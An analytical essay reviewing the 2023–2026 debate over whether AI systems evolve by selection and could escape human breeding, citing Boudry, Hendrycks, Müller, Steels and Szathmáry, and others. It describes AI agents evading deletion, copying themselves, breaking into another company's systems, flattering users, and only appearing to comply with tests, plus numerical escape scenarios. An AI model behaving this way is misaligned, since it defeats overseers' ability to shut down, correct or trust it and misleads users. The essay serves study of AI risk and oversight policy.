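AI development differs somewhat from the clear cases of evolution. Developers borrow ideas from rival companies, which mixes the lines of descent, and they sometimes replace a whole design at once. Mixed descent cannot matter much, since bacteria also pick up genes from distant relatives and they clearly evolve. Boudry and Friederich treat foresight as the most important consideration.

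Without a breeder, selection spreads a trait because it helps its bearers leave copies, or because it is linked to something that does, so most complex traits should serve survival and reproduction. This need not hold under breeding, because a breeder can favour a trait that would be fatal in the wild, keep a poor variant because its descendants might be useful, or reject a good one because of what it might do later. Predicting the outcome of breeding therefore requires knowing what the breeder wants and can detect.

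Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's broad definition, which includes breeding, to show that AI will evolve, and then predicts results typical of selection without a breeder. This criticism seems right. Hendrycks argues in an appendix that the distinction matters little, because competition forces developers to choose whatever keeps them competitive. But customers and regulators help determine what keeps a developer competitive, and few customers want an agent that refuses to be switched off.

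### Does the market already select among AI products?

AI products meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution, because they vary, new versions inherit features from old ones, and products that sell well get more successors. Boudry and Friederich accept this, and they mention what Darwin called "unconscious selection", in which people who keep and breed from the animals they like best can change a breed without planning to. The AI market looks much like this. Millions of customers choose products for their own reasons, and together they influence what the next models are like.

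Unplanned breeding can have bad results. In the simulated market that charged for long answers, selection produced agents that were usually wrong, although nobody wanted wrong answers. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, and point to aviation and nuclear power, which have become much safer. The airline Pan Am, for example, went bankrupt partly because of legal settlements after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed failures in its security.

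These examples are encouraging, but regulators deserve much of the credit, and a plane crash is hard to hide from customers. A user of an AI system may never notice a subtly wrong answer, and sometimes the harm falls on other people. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors, because it has far more uses and engineers understand its workings less well. The market can therefore favour harmful traits when buyers can't see them or the harm falls on others, but it does not follow that these traits will include a drive for power.

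### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in PNAS on what they call evolvable AI. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines this as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Ray's Tierra was a small ecosystem of this kind, though it was confined to a simulated computer.

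Müller, Steels and Szathmáry do not claim that AI has already escaped its breeders. They argue that breeding could lead to an ecosystem, for reasons set out in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*:

- Farmers have bred animals for traits that do not help them escape, while developers breed AI for intelligence, which might.
- Any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for the ability to evade control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.
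- AI can inherit what its predecessors learned and can design its own improvements, so it could evolve much faster than animals do.
- An evolving system can do harm without being clever. The rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals, and it has no brain at all.

*Robot Evolution* had made a similar point about physical robots, which could do significant harm with only the intelligence of an animal.

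Imperfect control of AI agents can favour those that are best at avoiding removal. Suppose a million unwanted copies of an agent are running, and ten of them have an inherited trait that helps them avoid deletion. A clean-up deletes 99.99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, leaving about 100 ordinary copies and 5 evasive ones. If the survivors multiply at the same rate and a second clean-up deletes the same proportions, evasive copies will outnumber ordinary ones by 250 to 1. This happens only if the agents can keep reproducing between clean-ups. A company that withdraws a faulty model, and has the only copies, does not face this problem.

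### Is dog breeding a fair comparison?

Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. Breeders made many dog breeds gentle and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or not breeding from them. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems count as domesticated because people control their reproduction. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, because people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill.

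The comparison with breeding shows that competition to reproduce can make a population less selfish if the breeder favours gentleness. Breeders also don't need to understand what they are breeding. People bred dogs for millennia without knowing about genes, much as developers now train networks they can't fully understand. Breeding this way was risky, and potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties by accident.

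The comparison is weaker for intelligence, because nobody has tried to breed dogs that outperform people at intellectual tasks such as programming. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess computers became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent that writes and runs code can act on other computers. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, mention a test at OpenAI that year in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Those agents had not gone through generations of selection in the wild, so developers can lose control of an AI system that has not been bred for dominance.

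Boudry also holds that a desire for self-preservation or dominance must either be programmed directly or arise through thousands of generations of blind selection. This leaves out imitation. An AI has no wild ancestor whose instincts could return, but it learned from text written by people, who did evolve. OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-4o had learned how villains talk, and that a little fine-tuning could make it talk that way. Boudry would call this a mere appearance of malice, though he accepts that such an appearance can be worrying.

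### What a major transition would be

The full title of the PNAS paper warns of "a new major transition in evolution". Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the term "major transition" in a 1995 book for a few rare events that changed how life stores and passes on information, or what counts as an individual. Examples include the switch from RNA to DNA as the store of genetic information and the origin of bodies made of many cells.

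*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes changes in how information is stored from those that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. An animal's body is such a unit because its cells depend on one another and selection acts mainly on whole animals.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest that evolvable AI could change both the units of evolution and the material they are made of, and call the possible result "Life 2.0". Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) reports that they point to the growing complexity of AI systems, new ways of processing information, and teams of agents that make it harder to say what counts as a single AI. Open Forum objects that similar trends occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, and do not yet show that AI is a major transition. That objection seems right. A team of agents would resemble a body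 if whole teams reproduced and selection acted on the differences between them, which is not the case for a team that a user assembles for one task and then dissolves.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry replied in a PNAS commentary, accepting that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but calling the paper's view of how close it is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had pointed out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose connection strengths are public, so no single breeder is in charge. In his longer essay about the brooms, Boudry answers that medieval crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders. He also counts criminals who select AI for its ability to deceive as breeders, and attributes the harm to what they want. This is a good argument that such AI would not be wild, but it doesn't make the harm to victims any less serious.

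In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even careful breeding can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their visible behaviour, and tests can easily miss rare failures. For example, if a model does something disastrous once in a million answers, a test of 100,000 answers has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. A service that gives a billion answers a day would produce about 1,000 disasters in that time. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests.

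In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders have always judged animals by their visible traits. This is true, but a dangerous model, unlike a dangerous dog, can be in a million homes at once, so his reply does not refute the argument about rare failures. That argument concerns safety testing in general, however, and would apply equally to a model that had no descendants.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that precautions can do harm too. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine for fear of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

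This disagreement matters more for some policies than for others. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, which would probably block few useful products because few need to copy themselves unsupervised. The PNAS paper's wider proposal, for complete and centralised human control over the reproduction of AI, would restrict far more and seems hard to reconcile with publishing models that anyone can copy.

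Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably escape, by accident or because somebody releases them. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. He also says that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that well-behaved AI could help hunt down AI that misbehaves. He concedes that early humans were an important exception, because they drove several large animals to extinction. Whether people would be safer than those animals depends on how reliable their own AI is.

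### Does a deployed model have anything to gain?

Boudry's main objection to the reply concerns the word "deception". A moth with deceptive markings understands nothing, but the genes for those markings become more common if the markings fool predators. He argues that a deployed language model is different because its future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

This is correct for a single conversation, where a successful lie normally leaves the model's connection strengths unchanged and produces no extra copies of the model. But some habits outlast the model they appear in, as OpenAI's goblins did, just as a gene outlasts the moth that carries it. If users rated misleading answers highly, and a developer trained the next model on those ratings, misleading people would make the habit more common. By Boudry's test, the habit would then have a stake in the outcome, as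 a gene does. The process would still be breeding, because the developer makes the new model.

Boudry and Friederich make the related objection that the idea of AI evading its breeders by hiding its selfishness seems circular, because an AI with a motive to hide its selfishness must already be selfish. But a population can evolve to pass a test without having any motives, as Ofria's digital organisms did. Something similar could happen to AI if developers rejected a behaviour in testing but customers unknowingly rewarded it afterwards. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had warned about selection at several such stages.

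### Flattery and dependence

If people select AI systems that please them, the obvious result is flattery. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that flattery is the real danger, because nothing in the selection of AI would give it a desire to enslave or exterminate anyone. A flattering chatbot can confirm a person's unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions and make them more extreme. *Instrumental succession* also objects to treating AI as if it had evolved goals, and is concerned with people gradually handing over agency to AI.

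Hendrycks also predicted in 2023 that AI systems would flatter people. By his definition, flattery is selfish if it helps a product spread at its users' expense. Evidence that chatbots flatter people therefore fits both views. The more relevant question is how long AI will depend on pleasing people.

Lo and Zhao study this dependence mathematically. In their model, AI systems of the same lineage share equipment and can fail together, and people may prefer to restart the systems that helped them. An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a selfish copy leaves 2 copies in each round, while a helpful one leaves only 1.5. In one round out of ten, a shared failure stops every copy, and people restart only the helpful ones. If a share *f* of the lineage is helpful, its average logarithmic growth per round is

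0.9 ln(2 − 0.5*f*) + 0.1 ln *f*,

which is greatest when *f* = 0.4. An entirely selfish lineage dies out at the first failure, and an entirely helpful one grows more slowly than the mixture. Selection therefore favours some helpfulness even though it costs copies in most rounds.

In this example, if the lineage learns to restart more than about 31% of its selfish copies without human help, the best share of helpful copies falls to zero. Lo and Zhao find that the advantage of helping also disappears if people can't tell which systems helped them. When tests are imperfect, very strong penalties can favour AI that only appears to comply. Their model is theoretical and not based on measurements of real systems, but it shows a weakness in the argument from domestication, because selection that makes AI helpful while it needs people may stop doing so once it no longer needs them.

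### How anyone would know that control had been lost

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody makes it measurable. They propose checking an AI system, including the software around the model, for five properties:

- It can create new copies or instances by itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
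- It has ways of varying, such as rewriting its own code.
- Something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark, profit or the ability to evade removal.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or rented servers.

Developers of high-impact systems would also have to record which earlier versions their prompts, memories and models came from. Rana and Singh would forbid systems from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require tests to confirm that the systems can still be shut down. These prohibitions are clear but don't set numerical thresholds. Many ordinary agents already keep memories, change their own tools and use the internet, so the ability to make copies is probably the most informative item on the list.

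Control over reproduction is separate from control over selection, as *Real-World Robot Evolution* points out for robots. People could still choose which products succeed after some systems begin to copy themselves. AI could also take over the breeder's job. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will at first decide which systems get computing resources, while AI increasingly designs its own successors. Boudry and Friederich say that such evolution would not be blind, because the AI would plan it. This planning would make the process less clearly Darwinian, but people could also lose control of it.

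Unauthorised copies that kept making further copies after people tried to stop them would be stronger evidence that reproduction had escaped control than a single copy made in a test, which does not show this. For the population to grow, each copy would have to make more than one new copy, on average, before somebody deleted it. If a copy makes a new one every ten days on average and survives for five, it leaves an average of 0.5, and a population of 1,000 shrinks to about one in ten generations. If it survives for twenty days, it leaves an average of two, and the population grows about a thousandfold in ten generations.

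Large models are harder to hide than computer viruses. A model the size of GPT-3 has 175 billion connection strengths, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and it needs expensive hardware to run. An agent could instead copy only its prompts and code and use a model on a company's servers, but the company could then cut off its access.

To show that natural selection was under way, investigators would also have to find inherited differences among the copies and a variant that spread faster than chance could explain. Computer viruses have shown little sign of sustained adaptation, largely because random changes usually break them. An escaped agent that could write working code would not have to rely on random changes.
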